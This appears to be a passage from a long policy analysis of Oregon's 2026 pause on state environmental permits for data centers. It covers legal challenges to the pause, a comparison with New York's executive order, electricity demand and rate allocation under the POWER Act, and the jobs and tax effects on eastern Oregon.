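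The state can argue from these examples that lawmakers know how to write a deadline and chose not to write one here. That argument is reasonable on how long DEQ may take, but it is much weaker evidence that lawmakers meant to let DEQ stop deciding altogether.

The 60-day limit for construction notices does not give new data centers a way around the pause. Under Oregon Administrative Rule 340-210-0205, new sources that need a permit do not use the notice process, and ORS 468A.045 forbids building them without the permit.

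An existing data center could probably still make some minor changes during the pause, even if DEQ never responds, because Kotek's list of four permits does not include construction notices. Under Oregon Administrative Rules' *Notice of Construction and Approval of Plans*, a company that gives notice may start the most minor changes, called Type 1, after 10 days and Type 2 changes after 60. DEQ can halt the waiting period by telling the company that its change belongs in another category, or prohibit the work if it would break the law. Type 3 and 4 changes need a new or modified permit first. Companies could once start some of that work by notice and modify the permit later, but Oregon DEQ guidance describes a rule change that ended this option.

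### The governor's statements about her powers

On September 8, the Oregon Governor's Office said that the state "currently lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium on data center ..." Kotek told a rally that day that she wanted the Legislature to pass one in 2027, Willamette Week reported. In October, after she paused the permits, her office told OPB that they were "within the agency's administrative authority."

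Both statements can be true if "moratorium" means a law that forbids development. Counties can still approve zoning during the permit pause, and a data center that needs no DEQ permit can go ahead, as the battery-backed Verrus project in Salem might. Kotek's staff could say they never claimed the power to ban data centers, only to hold back certain permits.

DEQ plainly has authority to issue air and water permits. The dispute is over whether that authority includes withholding them from one industry for almost nine months, regardless of whether applicants qualify, and the October statement does not show that it does. A county clerk has authority to issue marriage licenses, but it would be strange to conclude that the clerk may stop issuing them while the Legislature debates marriage law.

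The state could make a stronger version of this argument by presenting the pause as Feldon's own decision about what her staff work on, since ORS 468.045 lets her, as DEQ's director, regulate "the assignment and performance of its business." But the section requires her to do this consistently with other law, including the permit rules. Sparrow's explanation that regulators stop because they follow the governor's order also makes it harder to describe the decision as Feldon's.

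The September statement covered the authority of the whole state government, including DEQ. If the state had no power to halt data center development then, DEQ still had none in October, because the Legislature passed no law in between to change that. The two statements are therefore consistent only to the extent that the permit pause falls short of a moratorium. For a new hyperscale campus with diesel generators, the pause and a moratorium differ little in practice.

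A judge would not treat either statement as settling the law, because a governor's office can overstate or understate its own powers. Opponents can still use the September statement as evidence that Kotek wanted a moratorium, believed she could not impose one, and then used permits to get most of the same effect.

### The November 11 petition

When the Umatilla City Council declared its emergency in October, it hoped to persuade Kotek to reverse the pause but did not rule out legal action. City manager Dave Stockdale wrote that the city should not have to wait for companies to abandon investments before acting. Three weeks later, the city and Umatilla County filed their petition in circuit court.

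According to OPB, the petitioners mainly argue that Kotek did not amend, suspend or repeal any DEQ rules, so the agency should continue to judge applications on their merits. They call the pause a "categorical suspension" and ask a judge to order DEQ to resume processing data center permits. They also say the pause threatens more than $1.2 billion in private investment. DEQ declined to comment on the petition.

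The argument about the rules is strong. Oregon courts generally hold agencies to their own rules until the agencies change them, and the rule on NPDES permits requires review of each application "on its own merits." Oregon has a procedure for rewriting the current standards if Kotek or the commission thinks they are too weak.

The pause can also fairly be called "categorical," because it depends on the type of business instead of its emissions. DEQ can still issue a permit for a hospital's diesel generator but not for an identical one at a data center, although both emit the same pollution in an hour of testing. The state could answer that data centers differ in scale, since a single campus may have 100 generators, but DEQ's rules already account for scale by limiting the whole site's emissions.

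The request to resume processing is less useful, because DEQ could say its staff are already drafting permits. A more useful order would require DEQ to publish finished drafts for comment, hold any hearings the rules require, and decide applications whose comment periods are over.

### Ways to challenge the pause

OPB's story does not say which legal remedy the petition relies on. Oregon law offers at least three, and a challenger can combine them.

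One option for a challenger is mandamus, a court order that compels an official to perform a duty. The challenger must show that the law clearly imposes the duty and that no other adequate remedy is available. A court can use mandamus to make an official decide, but cannot dictate the outcome when the decision involves judgment. It could order Feldon to decide on the Boardman permit, for example, without ordering her to approve it. The state would argue that "as expeditiously as possible" is too vague to create a clear duty on any given day, and that the challenger should use the state's administrative procedures law instead.

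That law, in ORS 183.490, lets a court compel an agency to act if it has unlawfully refused or unreasonably delayed. It is probably the best fit for the pause because it doesn't require a fixed deadline. In a 2016 case about a DEQ mining permit, the Oregon Supreme Court said that suits over agency orders, if there was no contested case, begin in Marion County, which includes Salem, or in the county where the petitioner resides or has its main office. The same rule applies to suits to compel action, so the city and county can file locally.

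DEQ will probably argue that nothing unreasonable has happened. Drafting continues, the pause has an end date, and applicants in many industries already wait more than 18 months. The Oregon Secretary of State's audit *DEQ Should Improve the Air Quality Permitting Process* called for a smaller backlog in 2018. DEQ can also point to *Priority of department work schedule* in the Oregon Revised Statutes, which requires it to prioritize certain sources of air pollution, including those that need federal operating permits. Oregon's data centers do not currently need those permits, so DEQ could reasonably put some of their applications lower in the queue.

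These defenses are strongest for an application that is still under review, since the pause may delay it little or not at all. They are weak once a draft is ready, because the governor's instruction is then causing the delay, and a court can consider the reason for a delay as well as its length. Now that Kotek has the advisory committee's report, DEQ would mainly be defending a wait for legislation that might not pass.

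A third possible argument is that the pause is a rule adopted without the required procedure. Oregon defines a rule broadly, as an agency directive or statement of general applicability that sets or carries out policy. The pause appears to be generally applicable because it covers every new or expanding data center in the state. Agencies normally must give public notice and take comments before adopting a rule. Under ORS 183.400, a challenger can ask the Court of Appeals to invalidate a rule if the agency skipped those steps.

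The definition excludes the governor's executive orders and some internal government communications. Because Kotek wrote a letter rather than an executive order, she may have given up the clearest exemption, although the state could argue that the letter is an executive order in substance. The exception for internal management directives does not cover directives that substantially affect the public. A challenger would do better to attack DEQ's practice of stopping drafts at public comment than the letter itself, because DEQ is undoubtedly subject to the rulemaking law.

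A suit challenging the letter directly as an agency order must usually be filed within 60 days, which would mean by December 8 if a court counted from the date of the letter. There are good arguments for a later deadline, since DEQ did not serve the letter on applicants, but relying on them would be risky. A claim about continuing delay has no such obvious deadline.

### Who has standing to sue

The petitioners' biggest problem could be standing, the requirement that a party have enough at stake to bring a case, because companies, not the city and county, apply for data centers' air permits. The local governments' expected losses depend on what those companies would have built and paid in taxes and fees.

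The City of Umatilla has a more direct interest in wastewater. Data centers there use the city's sewers, so the pause can affect the city's own DEQ permit. If the city has applied to change or renew that permit to accommodate a data center, DEQ is delaying the city's application. OPB does not mention such an application. Without one, the state could argue that the city and county are trying to enforce Amazon's rights rather than their own.

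A company with a finished draft would be a stronger plaintiff, and Amazon is the obvious candidate, but news outlets have not reported that it has sued. Its vice president for public policy, Shannon Kellogg, told OPB that the company would "continue to advocate for policies that protect communities and support responsible growth," which sounds more like a plan to lobby than to sue.

A trade group such as the Data Center Coalition might need a member company to sue alongside it. As an exception to the usual rules, ORS 468.067 lets associations sue over Title V permits on behalf of affected members, but Oregon's data centers do not have Title V permits. Standing is easiest to establish in a challenge to an unadopted rule, because ORS 183.400 lets "any person" file one.

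### *Oregon-Columbia Chapter of AGC v. ODOT*

A recent dispute over highway contracts shows how a challenger might combine these remedies. The Associated General Contractors (AGC), a trade group, objected to labor terms that ODOT wanted to use for certain projects. It filed three cases, according to the Oregon Supreme Court's opinion in *Oregon-Columbia Chapter AGC v. ODOT* (2025). Two were petitions to the Court of Appeals under ORS 183.400, one challenging a formal ODOT rule and the other arguing that an agreement with labor unions was invalid because ODOT had not followed rulemaking procedures. The third asked a circuit court to stop ODOT from using the agreement.

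The circuit judge issued a preliminary injunction barring ODOT from using the agreement until the appeals courts ruled on its validity. A labor council then asked the Supreme Court for mandamus to overturn the injunction. On April 10, 2025, the court dismissed that request as moot because it had decided the agreement's validity the same day in a separate opinion, S071452.

The case bears more on procedure than on Kotek's powers, because the dispute was not about a governor's authority. It shows that a challenger can attack an unadopted rule in the Court of Appeals while asking a circuit court for quicker relief, but the dismissal did not decide whether the injunction was proper. Opinion S071452 is the place to start when drafting a claim about an unadopted rule, though a negotiated labor agreement differs enough from a governor's instruction that the answer for one would not settle the other.

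An injunction against the pause would also be harder to get. AGC wanted a judge to stop ODOT from doing something new, while Umatilla wants a judge to make DEQ act. Judges are usually more cautious about that kind of order, which would give the petitioners much of what they seek before the court had fully heard the case.

A federal judge in Oregon halted a U.S. Department of Defense freeze on wind project reviews before a final decision in the case, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Says DOD Wind Project Blockage Was Unlawful*. The judge found that the freeze's opponents would probably prove that the department had missed review deadlines. The ruling is encouraging for Umatilla, but those opponents had deadlines to rely on. It also involved a federal agency, so it does not bind an Oregon circuit court.

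Early relief matters because an ordinary appeal would probably outlast the pause. In the highway dispute, four months passed between the Supreme Court's hearing and its decision, even though the Court of Appeals had sent the case up without deciding it first. If the pause ends on July 1, the state could ask the courts to dismiss the Umatilla petition as moot. Oregon law lets courts decide some moot disputes if the challenged action could happen again and would usually end too soon for review. Such a ruling could restrain a future governor but would not undo the delay to applicants.

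### New York's Executive Order No. 62

New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused data center permits on July 14, 2026, almost three months before Kotek. The legislature had passed a bill on June 4 for a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centers with peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Hochul instead signed an executive order, which DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes as narrower than the bill. The order applies to the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), New York's counterpart to DEQ.

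| | Oregon | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Letter to the agency's director | Formal executive order |
| Minimum size | None reported | 50 megawatts |
| Exemptions | None reported | Facilities mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care |
| Applications already filed | DEQ keeps drafting but stops at public comment | DEC holds those that were pending or incomplete on July 14 |
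| What ends the pause | A date, July 1, 2027 | Completion of a statewide environmental study |

The order is clearer than Kotek's letter about which projects it covers. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a project may be treated differently if DEC had already found its application complete by July 14. A similar cutoff in Oregon would probably have spared the Boardman application, which had reached public comment, and so removed the plaintiff with the best case while still stopping most later projects.

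New York also limited its pause to discretionary approvals, which require officials to exercise judgment. The pause does not cover ministerial approvals, which officials must grant to anyone who meets fixed requirements. Mandamus is most effective for ministerial approvals, so the limit makes the order easier to defend. Accounts of Kotek's letter do not mention this distinction.

Oregon's pause has a more certain end than New York's, which lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes studying data centers' effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul has said this should take about a year, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), but Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* points out that the order sets no hard deadline. The order also requires a technical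 conference by December 31 and a white paper by February 12, 2027, but these are for separate work on grid connections and don't end the pause. The difference helps Oregon, because an open-ended delay is easier to call unreasonable than one with an end date.

New York's reason for waiting is easier to defend, however, because DEC could learn something relevant to the permits it is holding from an environmental study. Oregon's remaining reason, that lawmakers might change the law, could apply to almost any permit in any year.

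Even a formal order leaves doubts about a governor's power. Davis Wright Tremaine says it is unclear how far Hochul may suspend permit processing in New York, whether her order creates new requirements without rulemaking, and whether companies that have already invested heavily have a right to continue. Hochul has a more direct line of authority than Kotek, because New York's governor appoints the head of DEC with the state senate's consent.

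Another state could issue a formal order with a size threshold and exemptions, as in New York, and set a fixed end date, as in Oregon. In a state with an independent environmental commission, the commission should adopt the pause and explain in writing how it serves the permit laws.

### What a win for Umatilla would change

If the court rules for the city and county, DEQ would probably have to move finished drafts through public comment and decide on them, but it would not have to approve any. A company that still needed a risk assessment or exhaust modeling would have to finish it. An order limited to Umatilla's own wastewater permit would leave Amazon's air permit for Boardman on hold.

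If a court blocked the pause, the state could appeal and ask for the order to be put on hold in the meantime. Kotek could issue a formal executive order, which would settle the letter's status but not the conflict with the permit rules. The commission could adopt a temporary rule, or the Legislature could pass a moratorium, which would give the state the authority that her office said it lacked in September.

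## Electricity demand, grid capacity and household bills

Data centers are the largest source of growth in Oregon's electricity demand, and they have probably added to household bills. For customers of Portland General Electric (PGE), the state's largest utility, the addition appears small compared with recent rate increases, judging from the available figures. The permit pause can do little about demand or bills, because it delays only some projects and most of their electricity use is still years away.

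### How much electricity data centers use

Utility planners measure energy in average megawatts. One average megawatt is a megawatt produced continuously for a year, according to The Spokesman-Review. The Northwest used about 22,000 average megawatts in 2024, with peaks of about 35,000 megawatts in winter and 33,000 in summer. These figures cover Oregon, Washington, Idaho and western Montana, the planning area of the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, which was set up under a 1980 federal law.

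Wirkkala and Ferreira estimate that Oregon's data centers used about 1,600 average megawatts in 2025, or 7 percent of the regional total. They account for a much larger share of the growth in demand. Regional demand was fairly flat from 2010 to 2020 even as the population grew, and the Northwest Power and Conservation Council attributes part of the rise since then to data centers. In an Oregon Department of Energy presentation, *Data Centers and Energy, Overview and Trends*, Bayer (2026) reported that electricity sales to the state's businesses and industry rose 39 percent between 2014 and 2024, while sales to homes rose 6 percent.

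A PGE executive told the Oregon Governor's Data Center Advisory Committee in May that data centers make up about 13 percent of the company's load, according to the committee's meeting summary, *Session 4* (2026). PGE's area uses about 12 percent of the region's electricity, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Technical Appendix F*. These figures imply that data centers in PGE's area use roughly 340 average megawatts, only about a fifth of Oregon's data center demand. Most of the rest must be in central and eastern Oregon, where other utilities serve the hyperscale campuses. Google's campus in The Dalles is served by Northern Wasco County People's Utility District, whose load tripled from 90 megawatts in January 2016 to 277 in January 2026.

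All of these figures are approximate because Oregon has no complete record of how much data center capacity companies have installed. The council infers data center demand from utilities' sales figures. If a utility's business sales jump and data centers have opened in its area, the council attributes the growth to data centers or chip factories. This method can overestimate demand where other industries are also growing and underestimate it where they are shrinking.

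### Forecasts and the risk of a shortage

The main regional forecast is in the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Draft Ninth Power Plan* (2026), published on August 12. Its range for data centers and other high-tech industry depends on how many announced projects the council expects companies to build:

- The low case uses utilities' own low forecasts where they exist. Otherwise it assumes that 40 percent of the growth they expect will happen, or that growth continues at its average pace of the past eight years.
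- The medium case assumes that growth continues at the pace of the past four years. For utilities that are new to data centers, it assumes 80 percent of what they expect.
- The high case assumes that every announced project opens on schedule.

Demand rises quickly until about 2030 in all three cases and more slowly after that. The council finished the draft two months before Kotek's pause, but it had already listed permitting among the factors that could limit growth. Its totals are higher than actual demand is likely to be because they don't subtract the savings from future energy-saving programs, which the council counts as a way of meeting demand.

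The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency, sells power from the Columbia basin's dams and owns about 70 percent of the region's transmission system. The forecast in its *2026 White Book* (2026) depends heavily on how much water the rivers carry. The consulting firm E3 (2026) studied a wider, six-state area for 22 utilities and found a large gap between supply and demand by 2030, even with modest data center growth.

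| Forecast | Covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wirkkala and Ferreira | Oregon's data centers | About 1,600 average megawatts in 2025 and 2,800 in 2030 |
| Northwest Power and Conservation Council | All demand in the Northwest | From 22,000 average megawatts now to between about 30,000 and more than 40,000 by 2046 |
| Bonneville Power Administration | The federal power system | 408 to 931 average megawatts short under cautious water assumptions, but a surplus in a median year |
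| E3 | Six states | 9,000 megawatts short by 2030 |

The director of the utilities' regional planning group similarly said that the region has moved from a surplus toward "not having enough power at critical times" (American Public Power Association, 2026).

E3 found that much of the need for new supply comes from population growth, economic development and the closure of coal plants, according to OPB's *Data center uncertainty is making power grid planning difficult, experts say* (2026). But of the demand drivers E3 lists, only data centers have a "large" effect on both average and peak demand, while electric vehicles and new buildings have a medium effect.

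The greatest danger to the grid is a long cold spell. In January 2024, low temperatures, low water, limited gas supplies and transmission outages nearly forced utilities to cut power to customers, as Elaine Hart of Sylvan Energy Analytics told the advisory committee. Batteries that run for a few hours help little when a shortage lasts for days. Data centers add to the problem because they use about as much power on the coldest days as on any other.

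Portland General Electric's system is seriously constrained for only about 200 hours a year, or 2 percent of the time. A data center that could cut its demand during those hours would need much less new infrastructure. A Bonneville Power Administration planner suggested using backup generators until new lines are ready, but most Oregon air permits do not allow data centers to run them for this purpose.

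Companies and utilities have asked to connect about 40,000 megawatts of new demand to the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA) system, including some 30,000 for data centers. That is close to the peak demand of the whole Northwest. BPA's planner described much of the demand as speculative, so the waiting list is a poor forecast, which makes it hard to plan for data centers.

Building power plants for customers who never arrive would be expensive. In the 1970s, high forecasts led the region to plan five nuclear plants in Washington. Only one operated, and the Northwest is still paying for the mistake. The council now recommends adding 9,000 megawatts of renewables, 5,200 of storage and 2,100 of natural gas between 2027 and 2032, along with energy savings. OPB (2026) reported an estimated cost of $2.3 billion. That is about $140,000 per megawatt, far below the usual cost of building a wind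 or solar farm, so the $2.3 billion may be an annual figure.

### How a data center can change a household's bill

A private utility adds up the money it needs each year to run its system, pay for its power plants and lines, and give investors a return. The Public Utility Commission (PUC) then divides that total among classes of customers, such as homes, small businesses and factories. If the utility builds a plant or a line for a data center, the cost becomes part of the total, and other customers may pay some of it.

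Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year to supply 10 million megawatt-hours, or $100 each. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours pays $1,000 a year. A data center then opens and uses 2 million megawatt-hours. To serve it, the utility spends another $300 million a year, or $150 per megawatt-hour, because new plants and lines cost more than old ones. If everyone shares the costs according to use, the new rate is:

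($1,000 million + $300 million) ÷ 12 million MWh = $108.33 per MWh

The household now pays $1,083. The data center pays about $217 million, which is $83 million less than the cost of serving it. The table compares this with other possibilities.

| What happens | Household's yearly bill |
|---|---|
| No data center opens | $1,000 |
| New supply costs $300 million a year and everyone shares it | $1,083 |
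| New supply costs $300 million a year and the data center pays for it | $1,000 |
| New supply costs only $160 million a year and everyone shares it | $967 |
| The data center closes, leaving $200 million a year in costs for the other customers | $1,200 |

The $967 bill illustrates the industry's argument that large customers can lower everyone's rates. If existing plants and lines have spare capacity, a new customer helps pay for them without adding much cost. Gabe Tabak of Verrus, the company that wants to build in Salem, told the advisory committee that the grid is only about half used on average. The effect on bills depends on whether the new customer brings in more revenue than it costs to serve. With a shortage forecast for 2030, new supply in the Northwest is likely to be expensive.

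The $1,200 bill is the worst outcome for households, even though the data center paid its full costs while it was open. Making a data center cover all its costs therefore requires a long contract as well as the right rate.

### What the POWER Act requires

Oregon's 2025 POWER Act, House Bill 3546, applies to facilities that can use at least 20 megawatts and mainly provide computing, data processing or web hosting. This includes cryptocurrency mines but not chip factories, however much electricity they use. Portland General Electric's version also covers landlords whose tenants run the servers, so a wholesale data center cannot avoid the rules by leasing out its space.

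The PUC must put these large-load customers in a separate class. It can either allocate costs to the class based on what it costs to serve, or assign costs directly to each data center. Each data center must sign a contract for at least ten years and commit to a minimum payment. The PUC must also consider whether the rates would make it harder for a utility to meet Oregon's clean-electricity targets.

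In *Order No. 26-154* (2026), issued May 7, the Oregon Public Utility Commission chose to divide Portland General Electric's (PGE) costs mainly by customer class. PGE now uses a formula called the Peak Growth Modifier to assign the cost of new power plants and transmission to the classes whose demand is growing. For example, if PGE spent $100 million on growth and data centers caused 80 percent of the recent increase in peak demand, they would pay $80 million. If PGE instead divided that cost by total peak demand, and data centers made up 13 percent of it, they would pay $13 million.

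Other parts of the order protect customers if a data center uses less power than planned or leaves:

- A data center pays transmission and generation charges on at least 90 percent of the capacity it reserves. One that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 still pays for 90.
- It pays the full cost of expanding the local distribution system to serve it.
- Contracts last 10 to 30 years, depending on the customer's size. A data center that leaves early owes the minimum charges for the rest of its contract, plus the value of the distribution equipment PGE built for it, according to Moser and Stevens (2026), in *POWER Act Implementation*.
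- Data centers of 100 megawatts or more pay an extra cent per kilowatt-hour toward energy efficiency, home repairs and similar help for households that struggle with their bills. For a 100-megawatt data center running at 80 percent of capacity, that comes to about $7 million a year.

The Oregon Citizens' Utility Board, which represents household customers, had argued in its *CUB Opening Brief* that PGE's proposal did not properly assign data centers their own costs. PGE wanted to stop assigning growth costs separately after three to ten years. The PUC sided with the board on that point, so data centers keep paying those costs until evidence shows that an asset no longer serves growth.

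The board had less success with the definition of growth. Decisions about whether new or increasing demand triggered a transmission project will start with PGE's own project documents. The board pointed out that PGE had classified a reliability project in Hillsboro, where data centers are growing fast, as a cost of the whole system. Customers could still share the cost of projects like this, although they can challenge PGE's classification in future rate cases.

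The Data Center Coalition called the changes too stringent and warned they could discourage companies from building in Oregon, according to OPB's *Portland General Electric’s data center customers to pay more for electricity* (2026). Large industrial customers worried that a formula based on recent growth might charge the wrong customers at first, because PGE is building transmission for demand that will grow over several years. The PUC tried to prevent this by including forecast demand in the formula.

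The new rates took effect on July 8 and apply to about 963,000 PGE customers, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers*. PGE had proposed raising large data centers' rates by 29 percent and cutting rates by 1.3 percent for homes, 3.7 percent for small businesses and 1.5 percent for industry.

For Pacific Power, the PUC instead announced a framework on November 16 that assigns costs directly to each data center through individual agreements, according to news releases grouped under the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Oregon PUC Approves Avion Water Rate Agreement* (2026). The PUC thought this would better suit the utility's rural, spread-out territory. Very large data centers pay the same one-cent surcharge. How well households are protected will depend on the terms of each agreement. Idaho Power, the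 third utility covered by the act, may get its own case later.

### Eastern Oregon's consumer-owned utilities

The POWER Act covers only investor-owned utilities, whose rates the PUC sets. It does not apply to the consumer-owned utilities that serve Amazon around Boardman and Google in The Dalles. Consumer-owned utilities, such as cooperatives and people's utility districts, belong to their customers or the public, and their local boards set the rates.

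These utilities say they already make data centers pay. Robert Echenrode, chief executive of Umatilla Electric Cooperative, told the advisory committee in June that the cooperative requires its large customers to obtain their own power and charges them for delivery (Oregon Governor's Data Center Advisory Committee, *Session 5*, 2026). Northern Wasco requires deposits, financial guarantees and contracts that make new customers cover the costs they cause.

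BPA's pricing also gives existing customers some protection. Consumer-owned utilities buy much of their electricity from BPA at a low rate based on the existing federal system. New data centers will probably count as "new large single loads," which do not qualify for that rate. Gray (2026) calls this principle "growth pays for growth" in *COU Perspectives on Data Centers and Large Loads*.

The arrangement looks sound, but no state regulator checks whether the charges cover the costs, so customers have to rely on their utilities' boards. This is a significant gap in the POWER Act, since PGE's territory has only about a fifth of Oregon's data center demand.

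### How much data centers have added to bills

Rates at some of Oregon's regulated utilities have risen more than 50 percent since 2020, according to OPB's *Portland General Electric to increase data center rates by 29%* (2026). OPB reported that homes and businesses had been sharing the cost of connecting data centers and that this had driven up rates, but did not say by how much.

PGE's July rate change gives a rough estimate of how much data centers had been adding to household bills. When the PUC moved data center costs to data centers, a typical household's bill fell by $1.91 a month (OPB, 2026), or about $23 a year. The monthly drop was less than a quarter of the $8 a month that PGE had added to household bills in April alone. If the new formula captures what households had been paying toward data centers, most of the recent increase came from something else.

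The true figure is probably higher than $23. PGE based the formula on demand growth over the previous three years, so households may still be sharing the cost of earlier projects. The formula also can't measure how much data centers raise prices across the region by competing for clean power and space on transmission lines. The PUC added its surcharge partly for this reason, writing that the burdens of very large customers "while difficult to quantify, are nevertheless real."

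Electricity rates have also risen because of aging equipment, clean-energy policies, wildfire prevention, insurance, legal damages, storm repairs and new supply to meet growing demand, according to the council's draft plan. General inflation explains part of the increase. Adjusted for inflation, household rates in the Northwest fell between 2015 and 2022 and have risen since, particularly in Oregon and Washington. The council did not estimate how much each cause contributed.

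Some consumer-owned utilities say data centers have kept their rates down. Echenrode showed the advisory committee charts in which Umatilla Electric's household rates stayed below broader benchmarks, and called the difference a "data center dividend." Northern Wasco also has some of the lowest household rates in Oregon. But both utilities can buy cheap federal power that PGE cannot get on the same terms, so their low rates do not show that data centers helped. A better test would be to compare Umatilla Electric with similar cooperatives that have no data centers.

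Bob Jenks, director of the Citizens' Utility Board, doubted that data centers would lower bills but thought they might slow the increases if regulators got the rules right. The Oregon Governor's Office says the POWER Act is intended to "slow upward pressures" on rates in the long term.

### Clean-electricity targets

Oregon's main clean-electricity law, House Bill 2021, requires PGE, PacifiCorp (Pacific Power's parent) and independent electricity suppliers to cut emissions from the power they sell. Emissions must be 80 percent below a baseline by 2030, 90 percent by 2035 and 100 percent by 2040. Because the targets limit total emissions, a utility that adds a large data center has to find enough additional clean power to serve it.

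Under the May order, PGE must check whether a new data center would cause it to miss the targets. If so, the data center has to wait until PGE has secured enough clean supply. A company can move ahead in the queue by paying the full cost of a specific renewable project.

This queue could delay some projects longer than the permit pause does. Much of Oregon's planned data center space is around Hillsboro, which PGE serves. A developer there might get its air permit soon after July 2027 but still have to wait for clean power. Unlike the pause, the queue has no end date, but the delay comes from a specific problem that the developer can help solve.

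The targets do not apply to consumer-owned utilities, so data centers in eastern Oregon can raise emissions without violating the targets. Bayer calculated that 39 percent of Oregon's electricity sales fall outside the law. Consumer-owned utilities must report their emissions but don't have to reduce them. Some must buy a minimum share of renewable power, but that doesn't cap emissions from the rest of the power they buy. If a cooperative or its data center customers buy electricity on the open market, some of it may come from gas or coal.

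House Bill 2021 also bars Oregon from approving new power plants of 25 megawatts or more unless they are emission-free, so developers would have to use sites in other states for most of the backup gas capacity the council recommends.

### What the pause can do to demand

Wirkkala and Ferreira's forecast implies that Oregon's data centers will add about 250 average megawatts of demand a year until 2030. If the pause delayed all of that growth by just under nine months, demand would be about 180 average megawatts lower than otherwise. That is 0.8 percent of the Northwest's current demand and 2 percent of the shortage E3 expects in 2030.

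The actual effect should be much smaller because companies with air permits can keep building, and those with finished buildings can keep adding servers. Applications that DEQ would not have decided before July anyway may lose no time.

Any electricity demand the pause prevents would mostly have come later, because a company that received its permit this winter would still have had to build the data center and install the servers, which usually takes a year or more. The pause therefore offers little help if a cold spell strains the grid this winter or next. By 2030, many of the delayed projects could have caught up.

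Some companies might cancel their Oregon projects instead. That would reduce demand on the state's utilities, but not necessarily on the regional grid. A data center that moves across the Columbia River to Washington would still compete for much of the same power and transmission.

Oregon would need more electricity even with a far larger slowdown. According to Bayer, the state's Department of Energy modeled a case in which demand from data centers and other tech companies was 50 percent below its main forecast. Total demand in 2030 would be 11 percent lower than forecast but would still grow by more than 25 percent.

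The pause is also unlikely to lower bills soon. PGE has asked for another $178.8 million a year from customers, an increase of about 4.8 percent, which it attributes to investments and operating costs. The PUC will decide in June 2027, and any increase would take effect by July 4, three days after the pause is due to end.

The pause could temporarily raise other customers' costs. PGE often builds equipment two years before a data center opens, according to the Citizens' Utility Board. If the pause delays the opening, other customers might pay for idle equipment unless the data center's contract already makes the data center pay. The PUC has warned that charging customers too early could violate state law, but it left the question for a future rate case.

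## Jobs, tax revenue and what the pause costs local governments

The permit pause delays revenue that local governments in Eastern Oregon were expecting, but existing data centers still pay what they already owe. The largest sums in the dispute are private investment, little of which becomes public revenue for up to 15 years because of property tax exemptions. Local governments would lose much more if companies built elsewhere, but the reported claims don't include a specific project that a company has cancelled.

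### The claimed losses

| Who made the claim | Claimed loss | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 13 | Thousands of jobs and billions of dollars in planned investment | Private |
| City of Umatilla, October 20 | $2.5 million a year in tax payments | Public |
| City of Umatilla, October 20 | $12 million in water infrastructure | Private money for public works |
| City of Umatilla and Umatilla County, November 11 | More than $1.2 billion in further investment | Private |

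News reports give these totals without the calculations behind them. OPB and McNamara reported Amazon's warning without saying how many projects it covered or how many of the jobs were permanent. The city and county say companies are "actively" negotiating the $1.2 billion in investment, so that figure may include deals that would have failed anyway. *Oregon city declares state of emergency over data center ban* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the private funding at risk at $5 billion, which may cover a different set of projects.

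Umatilla has four data center projects under way, according to *Eastern Oregon City Warns Data Center Freeze Could Cost Homeowners Tax Relief* (Megaw, 2026). One is about two thirds of the way through permitting, another is halfway, and two are under contract. The city's emergency declaration does not mean that it is short of money now, and the city manager has ruled out bankruptcy.

### How many jobs are at stake

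The best check on Amazon's claim about jobs is a study by Wirkkala, of the consulting firm ECOnorthwest, and Ferreira, of the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center. The July slides do not name a funder and give the study's purpose as informing the public and policymakers, not arguing for or against data centers.

Wirkkala and Ferreira started with 2024 payroll records from the three industries that employ most data center workers: data processing, computer system design and telecommunications. They used other methods to check whether the result was plausible. They counted only the people who operate data centers on site, leaving out contractors, corporate staff and temporary construction workers. They then used IMPLAN, a model of how industries buy from one another, to estimate indirect jobs, which are at suppliers, and induced jobs, which depend on workers spending their wages.

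| | Direct jobs | Indirect jobs | Induced jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating data centers | 2,630 | 4,200 | 3,600 | 10,400 |
| Building data centers, yearly average | 3,900 | 2,200 | 4,400 | 10,500 |

Together, operations and construction support about 0.8 percent of Oregon's jobs. The direct count is the most reliable part because it comes from payroll records. Models like IMPLAN estimate the activity connected with an industry, not what the state would lose without it, because some of the electricians who build data centers, for example, would find other work.

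The direct count also depends on whom an analyst includes. *State and Local Incentives* (Albertine and Held, 2026) reports that Business Oregon, the state's economic development agency, estimates 7,600 direct jobs with average pay of $213,000. That is nearly three times as many jobs, probably because the agency counts a wider group of workers.

Wirkkala and Ferreira estimate that an average new hyperscale data center supports 1,200 jobs during construction and 209 once it is running, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. For a wholesale data center, their estimates are 730 and 46. Amazon's claim of "thousands of jobs" is plausible if the company cancels three or more hyperscale data centers. Three would support about 3,600 jobs during construction but only about 630 once they were running.

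A delay would cause smaller losses. If the pause stopped all data center construction in Oregon from October 9 to July 1, workers would lose about 2,800 job-years, based on the recent average of 3,900 direct jobs. They would get some of that work back when building resumed. The actual loss should be well below 2,800 job-years because projects with permits can continue.

If all 8 hyperscale and 19 wholesale data centers in Oregon's pipeline were built, they would support even fewer permanent jobs, about 2,500, most of them at suppliers and other businesses.

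Some of the slowdown would have happened without the pause. In August, before the pause, S&P Global (2026) projected that Oregon's data center capacity would grow 7 percent a year over the next five years, down from 29 percent a year between 2020 and 2025. It linked uncertainty about that growth to the state's new limits on tax breaks.

### How the tax exemptions work

A new data center can add billions of dollars to a county's property value while adding little to its tax revenue. Companies reduce their property taxes through three programs, which the Oregon State Assessors and Tax Collectors Association's *Administration of Data Center Valuation and Property Tax Incentives* (2026) explains from the counties' side. The amounts in the last row come from Albertine and Held.

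| | Standard enterprise zone | Long-term rural enterprise zone | Strategic Investment Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 to 5 years | 7 to 15 years | Up to 15 years |
| What is exempt | All qualifying new property | All qualifying new property | Value above the first $40 million to $150 million |
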